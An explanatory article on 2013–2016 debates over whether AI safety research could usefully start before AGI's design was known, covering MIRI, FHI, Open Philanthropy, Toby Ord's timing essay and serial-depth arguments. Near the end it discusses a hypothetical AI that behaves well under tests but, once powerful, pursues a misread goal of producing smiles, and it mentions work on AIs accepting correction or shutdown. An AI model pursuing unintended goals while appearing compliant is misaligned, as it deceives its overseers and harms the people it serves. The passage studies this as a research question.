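# Debates over the value of AI safety research done before AGI's design is known

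## What was in dispute between 2013 and 2016

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Between 2013 and 2016 nobody knew how to build it, and most of the experts who gave a date expected it to take decades. A small community, based mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, wanted to know whether useful research on making AGI safe could begin at once. Safety researchers usually have a specific system to study, such as a bridge they can load or an autopilot they can run in a simulator. Research done before AGI's design was known might apply only to a machine that nobody ever built. But if everyone waited until the design was clear, there might be too little time left to do the work.

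### The people and the money

The oldest organisation in the debate was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. For its first four years it consisted of Yudkowsky alone, and by 2006 most of its work was public outreach. In early 2013 it turned to technical research on "Friendly AI", its name for advanced AI whose goals are good for people, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. At the end of that year it had five full-time staff, one of whom, Yudkowsky, was a researcher.

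The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened at Oxford University in 2005, studied large questions about the future of civilisation. Its director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the most detailed argument at the time that advanced AI could be catastrophic. MIRI and FHI loosely divided the labour. MIRI tried to define technical problems and make progress on them, while FHI and some newer groups did more of the outreach to the public, policymakers and other funders.

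GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and recommends where to donate, looked at AI safety as a possible funder, partly because its readers were interested in MIRI. It investigated causes outside its usual field through GiveWell Labs, which it renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 (GiveWell, 2014). Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and became one of the field's main funders.

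The field was tiny. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that FHI and MIRI did almost all the AI safety work of 2014 and spent $1.75 million on it between them. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. These figures leave out mainstream computer scientists who worked on neighbouring problems for other reasons, such as proving that a program meets its specification. Muehlhauser reports in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) that MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014 and had four full-time technical researchers by March 2015. Thirty-five researchers had come to its workshops in 2013, three of them assistant professors or higher. In a field this small, two or three people's choice of what to work on determined a large share of what got done, which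 is one reason they argued about it so much.

Participants in the debate argued about when to do safety research, and seldom about how to stop AI, because few thought a halt was feasible. Muehlhauser wrote on MIRI's blog in June 2013 that superintelligent machines were "probably inevitable" unless some global catastrophe ended scientific progress first, and worried that the mathematics of safety would not be ready in time. If such machines were coming anyway, the remaining hope was for safety research to get ahead of AI capabilities.

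### The meeting of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI met with Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei to discuss MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of GiveWell, Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Steinhardt and Amodei later advised Open Philanthropy, and Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021.

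Karnofsky had called the meeting. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI was pursuing a bad strategy, and that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. He asked whether MIRI's work was likely to have any direct effect on whether AI turned out well, and whether MIRI was aiming at the right group of people. A little later he restated these as three questions, because Yudkowsky's answers had raised the possibility that MIRI, or a group like it, might one day have to build a safe AGI itself, and that its research was meant for that team more than for the world at large.

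The conversation ran to 62 pages. MIRI's summary lists twelve disagreements, from whether statistical methods could ever make an AI trustworthy to whether academics would take up the problem if someone simply explained it to them in English. Steinhardt drafted the summary, Yudkowsky supplied the statements of his views, and MIRI published it once all five participants were satisfied with the wording. The summary is therefore a reliable guide to who held which view, though Muehlhauser's team had edited and paraphrased the transcript it was based on.

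### Object-level and meta-level work

One of Karnofsky's two opening questions concerns object-level work and the other concerns meta-level work, a distinction that people in this debate used constantly. Object-level work is research on the safety problem itself. For example, *Corrigibility*, one of the 14 technical papers and reports that MIRI released in 2014, is about how to design an AI that would let its operators correct it or switch it off. Meta-level work improves or expands later object-level work. Examples include raising money, training people, working out which risk deserves attention first, and running MIRI's MIRIx programme, under which 14 groups around the world met to study MIRI's research problems.

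The terms "meta-level" and "object-level" were in everyday use. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), Muehlhauser admits to having neglected the "meta-level" job of measuring MIRI's progress, in part because the object-level work usually felt more urgent. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the FHI philosopher Toby Ord based an argument about timing on the distinction, recommending that meta-level work come first and that more of the research on specific risks be left for later decades.

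MIRI held five research workshops in 2013 to find people to hire, make its research problems more widely known, and make progress on those problems. A week of mathematics in Berkeley could be object-level work for a participant and recruitment for whoever funded it. So when someone in these years called early research a waste or good value, it matters whether they were counting the research progress or the recruitment.

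### What nobody knew about the design

Researchers had several different ideas of what an AGI might be. It might be a logic-based program that stores facts and rules as explicit statements and draws conclusions from them. It might copy the brain, either in full detail or in outline through algorithms taken from neuroscience. It might come from statistical learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit large amounts of data and its designers never write down the rules it ends up with. Artificial neural networks, loosely modelled on connections between brain cells, are one family of such programs. An AGI might also combine these approaches.

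Experts did not agree on which approach would lead to human-level AI. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts which approaches might contribute most. Respondents could choose as many as they liked, but no approach won a majority. Cognitive science was chosen by 47.9%, algorithms from computational neuroscience by 42.0%, neural networks by 39.6%, large data sets by 35.5% and logic-based systems by 21.3%. Almost a third (32.5%) chose methods as yet completely unknown, and 17.8% thought no method would ever succeed. The exact order matters less than the spread of answers, since Müller and Bostrom call their list of options an eclectic mix. Groups of experts also differed widely from each other. Complete emulation of the brain was chosen by 46% of the people from AGI conferences and by none of the most-cited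 AI authors.

There was the same uncertainty at the October meeting. Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" (a kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work). Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks were still around but had lost out. Steinhardt, who worked in the field, answered that they were "the hottest thing around", and the two then disagreed about whether the newer networks were the same thing as the old ones.

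In December 2026 the leading systems are large neural networks. Companies train them on enormous quantities of text, images and code, then train them further, by trial and error, to carry out tasks. These systems are closest to the statistical picture, which was a plausible but far from certain guess in 2013. MIRI's 2014 research agenda, the main technical programme of the time, placed little emphasis on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

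### How long they thought they had

People also turned to the survey by Müller and Bostrom for dates. Ord cites it as a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The median date among respondents from the "Top 100" AI researchers was 2050. In 2014, Ord took this to mean that most of the risk was some 25 to 35 years away.

The published paper counts 170 responses, out of 549 invitations. Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and had each respondent name the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians were these:

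| Group | Responses | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| "Top 100" AI authors by citations | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

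About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, later complained that the survey had oversampled "weird futurist conferences". The complaint is fair, but the choice of sample moves the middle estimate by only about a decade, from 2040 for the keenest group to 2050 for the most-cited authors. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and they may have been the ones who took the question seriously. A larger survey in 2016, of researchers who had published at major AI conferences, gave 2057 on the most similar question, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, though it defined the target differently.

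People on all sides ordinarily assumed that AGI was "decades away". At the October meeting, even Yudkowsky, who is often remembered for urgency, spoke of an AGI project "30 years from now". But the median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI don't show how wide a range of dates respondents thought possible. The typical respondent also saw a 10% chance of it by 2022, and Open Philanthropy cited that figure in a review of the field from about 2015 as a reason not to assume there was plenty of time.

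### Three questions that people ran together

Someone who said in 2014 that it was "too early" for AI safety research could have meant any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

Critics might have meant that research done so early cannot be useful at all. If the results depend on details of a design that nobody has seen yet, they may not apply to the AGI that is eventually built. Scott Alexander accepted on Slate Star Codex that anyone who wanted such work done needed to give at least some argument that progress was possible at this stage. He argued that the present task was the philosophical one of finding out what kind of problem this is, and that writing code should be left for later. Some early results that still hold, or still help, once the real systems exist would be enough to show that early research can be useful.

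They might instead have meant that the research has some value but is a poor use of scarce early effort. Judging that claim requires an estimate of what the same people and money could have done elsewhere. In his June 2013 post arguing for Friendly AI research, Muehlhauser listed alternatives to it, including research on strategy, better technological forecasting, and spreading the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources. He thought the most dubious and least examined premise in his argument was that Friendly AI research was the most promising way to make AI go well. In his essay, Ord addresses how early research compares with other uses of the same effort, and his answer does not require denying that such research sometimes succeeds.

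Or they might have meant that the work can wait, because other people will do it later and do it better. On this view even good early research loses most of its value, since it only speeds up what would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy considered it a substantial risk of working in the field that others might do the most important work once the dangers were close and easier to understand, making the early efforts redundant. Participants at the October meeting discussed a version of this in which everyone reaches a "watershed moment", agrees that AI is imminent, and starts to take its safety seriously. Amodei said that he had offered that theory himself. Whether it is true depends on how many capable people would turn up, how soon, and how much time they would then have, and very little on mathematics or the design of AGI. Yudkowsky did not claim to know why so few people were working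 on the problem in 2013, but he assumed that this would continue.

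## Toby Ord's case for putting direction and growth before specific research

In his July 2014 essay, Ord recommended that meta-level work come first. He was writing about existential risk in general, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, with AI as his main example. He assumed that work on such risks would go on for decades, and asked which kinds of work people should do early and which they should leave until later.

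### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines a woman who believes AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. He lists four ways that decade could turn out to have been partly wasted. AI might not have been the risk that most needed attention. She might have picked the wrong part of the AI problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway. Policy to regulate AI research might have mattered more than technical work. Ord later adds that she might have done the work more easily with tools that other people built in the meantime. He blames her for putting herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck" when she could have waited until she knew more, though not for failing to foresee any of these outcomes.

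Ord argues that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is, and where effort would help. He calls this problem nearsightedness. Because of it, an hour of work on the threat is worth more if it is done later, other things being equal.

Most of these ways to waste a decade have little to do with AGI's design. Someone who knew exactly how AGI would work could still duplicate what mainstream researchers were about to do, or neglect policy. So a proof that a piece of safety theory applies to every possible AGI would address only part of Ord's argument. However, a decade can be only partly wasted. If mainstream researchers would have solved the same problem ten years later, the early work still makes the solution available ten years sooner.

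The more specific an hour of early work is, the more value it loses to nearsightedness. Money, political influence, advocates and earning potential lose little, because people can redirect them to whatever turns out to matter. A fund set up for AI safety in 2014 could pay for work on neural networks in 2024, but a 2014 theorem about logic-based agents can't be redirected in the same way.

### Why some work should come early

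Ord weighs nearsightedness against three effects that make early labour more valuable. The first, which he calls course setting, is finding a better direction for the whole effort and switching to it. A movement heading the wrong way misdirects more effort the longer it continues, so an earlier correction is worth more. His example is a movement of effective altruists who are building up specialists in one existential risk when they should be building up people who could work on many things. He counts his own essay as course setting.

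Ord also argues for doing self-improvement early. Someone who is going to take a university degree should take it early in their career, because they'll have more years to use it. The same is true of better time management and political influence. An organisation can improve itself by becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse. Ord includes only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

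Growth is the use of labour now to get more labour later. In Ord's simplest example, someone works for an hour, invests the pay at a real return of a few percent a year, and can buy twice as much labour two or three decades later. Fundraising may bring a higher return for a few years, until the easy donors run out. Ord considers movement building the most important example, because the people who join will recruit others. He thinks a young movement could grow by more than 10% a year, and that an early hour of movement building "could very well" yield a hundred hours of labour later.

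Growth of this kind stops when a movement has reached most of the people who would naturally be interested. If the movement then stays the same size for a long time, Ord suggests treating the whole rise as a single act of self-improvement, like an organisation increasing the amount it can raise each year from $10,000 to $1,000,000. He also warns against growing too fast, since too many newcomers at once could lower the movement's quality, change its values or make it more likely to fall apart.

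Ord also gives serial depth as a reason to start early. This applies to research that must go through many stages in order, and he says it is the factor he is least certain of.

### What the numbers imply

Ord thinks it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done just before AGI arrives. He thinks it equally plausible that labour spent now on growth or direction produces ten times as much value as that later research. He offers no data for either figure and doesn't combine them, but if both are right, an hour spent now on growth or direction is worth at least a hundred times as much as an hour spent now on specific research.

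The hundredfold gap depends on what the "ten times" is measured against, which Ord leaves unclear. If he meant ten times the value of research done today, the gap is only tenfold. The hundredfold reading seems more natural, since he introduces both figures as examples of how much the timing of an hour's labour can change its value. His separate figure for movement building would widen the gap to a thousandfold, because an hour of recruiting would yield a hundred later hours worth 1 each, compared with 0.1 for an hour of research. But if only a tenth of those later hours went into good research, the recruiter's hour would be worth 10, and the gap would again be a hundredfold.

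For one hour of work to become a hundred in the 25 to 35 years that Ord allows, a movement has to grow by 14% to 20% a year, which fits his expectation of double-digit growth. At those rates, one hour becomes only four to six hours in ten years. Reaching a hundred in ten years would require growth of 58% every year. Spending on AI safety grew faster than that in 2015 and 2016, but from a tiny base.

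A shorter wait also makes the threat easier to see, so early research loses less of its value. Suppose Ord's two factors of ten each build up at a steady rate over 30 years, the middle of his range. The table below gives the value of an hour's work now for shorter waits, again counting an hour of specific research just before AGI as 1.

| Years until AGI | Specific research now | Growth or direction now | Ratio |
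|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

With ten years to go, growth and direction are still more valuable than specific research, but by a factor of about five. This estimate assumes a steady rate, which is a simplification. A young movement may do most of its growing in its first ten years, which would keep the ratio higher, and researchers may learn very little about AGI's design for a long time and then a lot at once.

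If recruiting is five times as valuable as research, a person's own talents can easily decide which they should do. The day after Ord's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that an excellent AI researcher should probably do research and an excellent evangelist should recruit. If recruiting were a hundred times as valuable, this advice would be wrong for almost everyone with any gift for recruiting. At five times, it is right for anyone who is more than five times as productive at research as at recruiting, and many researchers are.

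Another commenter questioned Ord's remark that 25 to 35 years is a long time. The survey's median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2022, only eight years after the essay. Ord later added a note to FHI's copy of the essay, accepting his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument that the chance of an early arrival is a substantial reason to do some object-level work sooner.

### When early research serves growth and direction

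Ord makes exceptions for some early object-level research. Specialists may have to study a risk before anyone can tell whether it is credible or which parts of it deserve attention, so their research can help set direction. Research may also give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream academics, who would add far more labour than the early researchers did. It also helps with fundraising and recruitment, since Ord thinks it would be "extremely difficult" to hold a movement together if everything stayed abstract for long. In all of these cases, he says, the research is worth doing early because of its effect on direction, self-improvement or growth.

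Muehlhauser had already given very similar reasons for moving MIRI in a seemingly opposite direction. When MIRI (2013) announced its shift to the mathematics of Friendly AI that April, it also said it would put less effort into public outreach. It had handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, and Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

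One of Muehlhauser's reasons was that clearly stated mathematical problems attract academics more easily than research on AI strategy, which tends to be speculative and to rest on assumptions they may not share. A mathematician with the right background can understand such a problem quickly, and may want to work on it without caring whether it matters to the world. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, read a draft of one result and commented on it within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

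Ord gave another reason at the October 2013 meeting, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript. He said technical problems attracted more intelligent people than strategy did, and he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to think about both. He was setting up a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and getting some of the mathematicians from MIRI's workshops to join, so mathematics would serve partly to recruit strategists.

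Muehlhauser also expected technical work to answer strategic questions that nobody could settle "from a philosopher's chair". For example, he wanted to know how many possible AI designs close to a Friendly one would be worse than an AI that destroyed everything in pursuit of a pointless goal, and how much extra work avoiding those designs would take. He thought people would learn this by trying to build the systems.

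These reasons closely match Ord's exceptions, so the two men disagreed more about amounts than about principles. Ord allowed for some early research within a programme that was mostly about growth and direction, while MIRI gave strategy only a minority of its research budget. Muehlhauser also had reasons specific to MIRI. FHI and a new centre at Cambridge University had more prestige for outreach than MIRI. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else on the technical side, and good strategy research was hard to buy because so few people could do it. The mathematics was also cheap, since MIRI expected most of its workshops to cost about $5,000 each. Ord's advice would have allowed MIRI to do mathematics while the field as a whole leaned towards growth, but the field was so small that MIRI's choice did much to determine its overall balance.

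Muehlhauser saw reasons for technical work beyond recruitment. He told the meeting that somebody had to start making technical progress because no one else would. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he worried that the world's elites would not take the problem seriously until AI was only a few decades away, leaving too little time for the mathematics. The change did produce research. MIRI estimated that it released about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined.

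At the October meeting, Steinhardt doubted the argument about talent. He thought that talk of attracting the most intelligent people was oversimplified, because people have different skills and mathematicians might not have the best ones for this problem. This is a serious objection to justifying early research by the people it brings in. A hard problem in logic attracts people who like logic, and they may be the wrong specialists if AGI turns out to be a large neural network. Nearsightedness then affects recruitment as well as research. Ord's hundred later hours have their full value only if the recruits can do the work needed later, or can retrain for it.

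### When to stop recruiting

Ord wants the emphasis on meta-level work to last "over the next decade". He expects the best career advice to shift from movement building or course setting to gathering flexible resources such as money, and then to specialist technical work, but he doesn't say how to tell when to move from one to the next. His schedule depends on the survey's median dates being about right. Ord says that quantitative models might improve on his account.

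Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, provided one for social movements in general. Suppose that a movement will eventually reach some fixed size whatever anyone does, and that recruiting only gets it there sooner. Then

Benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

In Ord's example, a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will end up with 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead of schedule. The benefit is an extra day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to join, or about 250 years of one person's work, which makes each recruit worth about 25 years. Each recruit is worth 2.5 years if the movement will only reach 20,000 people, and 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million.

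Cotton-Barratt concludes that young movements should give great weight to growth and that mature ones should usually do direct work, his term for object-level work. This comes closer to a rule than anything in Ord's essay: a movement should keep recruiting as long as a year of recruiting adds more than a year of direct work. But whether it does depends heavily on the movement's eventual size, and in 2014 nobody could have known whether AI safety would end up with a few hundred researchers or a hundred thousand.

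The formula also treats work as equally valuable whenever people do it, but research on making AGI safe has to be done before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in ten years, someone who joins today can contribute at most ten years of work in time. If new recruits need four years of training, that person can contribute at most six, and people who join in the last four years can't contribute in time. So the movement should stop recruiting some years before AGI, but it can't tell when to stop if it doesn't know when AGI will arrive. In practice, it should do some research all along and adjust the balance between research and recruiting as estimates of the date change.

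In 2017 Cotton-Barratt added that he had left out the effort of communication and coordination, which increases as a movement grows. Doubling a movement's size might therefore produce much less than double the value, and for some problems the ideal might be a fairly small community of people very well placed to help.

Funders face a similar choice between spending their money now and investing it to spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool to calculate the best spending schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, should together spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

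Ord recommended a mixture of activities whose proportions change over time. But his advice concerns the value of an extra hour, and each person who follows it can reasonably assume that somebody else will do the research. In a field with a handful of full-time researchers, that assumption could quickly prove false. If everyone recruited and nobody ever did research, the hundred later hours would all go into further recruiting, and nobody would make AGI any safer.

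Recruitment would probably suffer well before that. The commenter who raised comparative advantage under Ord's post argued that interesting research attracts people interested in research, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. The same commenter thought that people learn things from concrete work they could never learn from theorising about priorities, and that delay is risky because a movement may disband or its members may lose interest before they get to the real work. Cotton-Barratt took a similar view of promising areas with no track record, a description that fitted AI safety well in 2014. He thought that direct work showing that credible progress is possible may be one of the most effective ways to build a movement in such areas.

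If the distance to AGI makes it hard to choose a research topic, it should also make it hard to set a course for the whole field. Ord's own example, training generalists instead of specialists, avoids this problem because uncertainty is a good reason to do it. More detailed guidance in 2014, such as which approach to AI to prepare for, would have been about as likely to be misdirected as the research it was meant to guide.

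In January 2026 Toby Tremlett drew the forum's attention back to the essay and asked whether effective altruists had divided their resources correctly since. He also polled readers on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. One commenter, Mjreard, said it should have, because it was still short of the talent and power needed for big problems and had several times diverted people and money from things that were making it grow. The poll was about effective altruism as a whole, so it is only loosely relevant to AI safety. According to a summary of *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026), Ord still sees substantial value in building up the field and lists foundational research as another worthwhile long-term investment.

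## The case for laying theoretical foundations before the design is known

In his case for recruiting first, Ord treats hours of research as interchangeable. If an hour of movement building now yields a hundred hours of research later, the recruits can catch up on whatever nobody did in the meantime. People who wanted to start on the theory at once had three reasons to doubt this. Some research may require many steps in order, so late recruits couldn't make up for lost years. Builders may have to design an AGI for safety from the beginning, in which case they need the theory first. And some problems may arise in almost any AGI, so researchers could work on them before they know the design.

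### Steps that people must take in order

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether slower growth would improve the chances of Friendly AI (FAI), although he had grown up thinking of economic growth as a huge benefit. He pictured a race between Friendly AI and an AGI that people build without solving the safety problem. He thought that if Friendly AI lost, the most likely reason would be serial depth, meaning that a theory of stable self-improvement might take too many successive steps to develop. Such a theory would let an AI rewrite its own code repeatedly without losing its original goals.

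Yudkowsky expected this work to be mathematical and to depend on insights. He thought builders of an unsafe AGI could more easily combine many separate pieces, and would probably get more help from raw computing power. Faster economic growth would supply more teams and computers but no extra years, so he preferred a world in which unsafe AGI would arrive in 2055 to one in which it would arrive in 2035. He didn't propose slowing the economy, since he thought such attempts would have very small effects and many would be risky. But if he was right about the serial depth of safety work, researchers had a reason to start immediately, regardless of economic growth.

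An invented example shows how much the order of the work can matter. Suppose that two research programmes each consist of twenty tasks, and that each task takes one researcher a year. In one programme, every task needs the result of the task before it. In the other, the tasks are independent. The programmes would take this long:

| Researchers | Twenty steps in order | Twenty independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
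| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 20 years | 1 year |

If AGI is ten years away, two researchers can finish twenty independent one-year tasks in time, but no number of researchers can finish twenty that must be done in sequence. Real research falls somewhere between the two. If ten of the twenty tasks form a chain and the rest are independent, the programme takes at least ten years however many people join. Ord's hundredfold return on recruiting is therefore worth a great deal for independent tasks but very little for a chain that is already too long for the time left, unless a recruit finds a shortcut.

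Limited foresight is also a problem when each step of research builds on the last, because a wrong first step can spoil all the steps that follow. But researchers often find out that a step was wrong only by taking it, and that also uses up years they can't recover later.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, gave figures for what he called a slightly different argument. Suppose AGI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AGI takes 2,000. Each year people put 10 units into AGI and 1 unit into making it safe. If the economy never grows, AGI arrives after 100 years. If the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35 years.

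In both cases, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units when AGI arrives, because the two kinds of work stay in a ratio of ten to one. Economic growth only leaves less time for something else to change that ratio. To reach 2,000 units in time, safety work would have to grow 4% to 5% a year in the stagnant economy and 16% to 17% a year in the growing one. The higher rate happens to fall within the 14% to 20% that Ord's movement would need in order to turn one hour into a hundred.

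Wei Dai's figures therefore support Ord at least as much as they support Yudkowsky. A field that does 1 unit of work a year cannot get close to 2,000 just by starting early; it has to grow. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but answered that many of the likely reasons for the ratio to change centred on the effective altruism and rationalist movements, which were growing faster than the economy. These figures support early research only if some units must be done before others.

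Wei Dai also thought that giving an AI the right goals might be harder than keeping those goals stable, because it was a more philosophical problem and the world had much less untapped talent in philosophy than in technical subjects. On that view, people could recruit enough mathematicians later.

### Replies to the argument from serial depth

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had worked on mathematical logic with MIRI, thought Yudkowsky's argument relied on too many claims at once. He listed five:

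1. The future depends mainly on whether people build Friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory that keeps an AI's goals stable.
4. The main difficulty of that theory, compared with the work on unsafe AI, is its serial depth.
5. A 1% boost to this year's economy noticeably changes how much of the work people do in parallel.

Christiano wouldn't give any of these more than an even chance, and gave all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable, even the moon landing, by listing many conditions for it and leaving out the other ways it could happen. He thought critics who wrote such lists often included unnecessary steps and gave less than even odds to things he considered 90% likely.

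If the five claims are independent, giving each a 50% chance makes the chance that all five are true about 3%, and giving each a 90% chance makes it 59%. So the two men could have disagreed about as much as they did without either miscalculating the probability. Christiano answered that a long, specific story about the future really is unlikely, and that he knew of nobody with a good record of prediction who reasoned this way.

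The claims about the economy and about AGI coming soon don't matter to someone deciding in 2013 whether to begin theoretical research, since a long chain is a reason to start early even if AGI is far off. Three claims remain. If each has a 50% chance of being true, which is Christiano's maximum, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. That is a poor basis for a view about economic policy, but it is enough to justify a few people starting work on a problem of this size.

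Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions for the sake of argument but denied that growth makes work more parallel. If the economy grows while the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side. If better tools halve the time each step takes, the chain of twenty steps takes ten years. This would also weaken the case for starting early, because later researchers would get through the steps faster.

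Grace's reply fails if growth speeds up most activities without speeding up thought. She considered this possibility and found it "not obviously true", but it seems a real worry for mathematics. One of her examples, a robotic car, gives a researcher more hours to think, but an idea that takes a year of thought may still take most of a year. Another commenter pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that looks serial, and that mathematicians have explored some new areas quite quickly.

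Ord thought examples from business suggested that the need to do some steps in sequence justified starting only a couple of years early. Business may be a poor guide, since firms mostly choose projects they expect to finish soon, while a new branch of mathematics can take decades. But how early to start depends on how long the sequence is, and Yudkowsky's post doesn't estimate that. If AGI was 25 to 35 years away, as Ord thought in 2014, researchers facing three one-year steps could have waited until the late 2030s, while researchers facing thirty might already have been too late.

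### Building safety in from the start

At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky argued for early theory on the grounds that an AGI's builders would need to have worked with safety in mind "from the ground up". He had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its system safe. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he allows that some technique might turn any powerful system into a Friendly one, but says he doesn't know what it would be and isn't counting on it.

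Muehlhauser compared designing AGI with designing autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how a system will behave choose a very different architecture from engineers who just want to solve a problem with little effort. If AGI is similar, safety research that waits for the design will come too late to shape it. Not knowing the design also matters less, because researchers have to work out what somebody ought to build rather than guess what other people will build.

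Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to come first. He described a "sliding scale" in which the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building safety in from the beginning needs the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because someone has to persuade the builders before they start. The scale is a reason to do technical research, since more research gives people more time to apply it, but it also means the research has no sharp deadline. Steinhardt would still find a theory useful if it arrived after the design, while Yudkowsky probably wouldn't.

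Amodei asked how much of an AI had to be designed for safety from the ground up. He imagined that Google had built a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, using statistical methods whose inner workings nobody fully understood, and asked whether it would be unsafe to include it in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to include it, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was much more worried about parts that choose actions or change the system's own code. He thought people might be able to reuse parts of someone else's AI, but probably couldn't add a safe overall architecture to a finished system. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that everything must be safe from the ground up.

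He had two main reasons for treating the core of the system differently. One was that false beliefs tend to be easier to detect than changed goals. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the parts of the system that still work correctly can detect the error. But if a tenth of its goals change, its predictions may all stay accurate, so the other nine-tenths have no signal that anything is wrong.

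The other reason is that a system may behave well only because its circumstances limit it. Yudkowsky's example was an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. As long as it can do this only by making people happy, ten thousand tests will show happy people. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it does that instead of making people happy. The AI's goal was the same all along, but its programmers had misunderstood it.

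Steinhardt and Amodei thought this would be a very badly made AI. Amodei found it strange that a system with such a detailed understanding of what makes people smile would have such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes constantly, so an AI that can't cope with change won't achieve much. But the AI in the example does cope with change, and uses its new abilities to pursue a goal that nobody meant it to have. Their stronger objection is that builders may be unlikely to give a capable AI such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the builders might not know what its goal was, and would have only its past behaviour to judge by.

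The argument for designing in safety from the start also assumes that safety researchers can influence the design. Yudkowsky expected about 10% of the work on Friendly AI to go into specifying how the system should determine its goals, and the other 90% into building the rest of the AI so that those goals survived self-improvement. Most of this theory would be useful mainly to people building an AGI in the way it recommended. Muehlhauser admitted it was "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a small nonprofit could build one before the rest of the world did. If AGI came from a clumsy assembly of methods, as he expected, its builders might ignore the theory even if it was ready in time.

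### Problems that almost any AI would have

Scott Alexander gave an argument in 2015 that requires neither a long chain of research nor any influence over the design. He set it out in five steps:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Humanity's survival will then depend on whether that AI's goals match its own.
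4. Useful research on this problem is possible now.
5. People should probably start now, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps and around 50% confident in each of the last two. If the five steps are independent, the whole argument has slightly more than a one in five chance of being right. His readers mostly accepted the first three steps but rejected the conclusion that it was already worth worrying.

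Participants in the debate disagreed about a comparison with computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, out of reach of German spies. AI safety research done in 2015 might look just as silly in hindsight.

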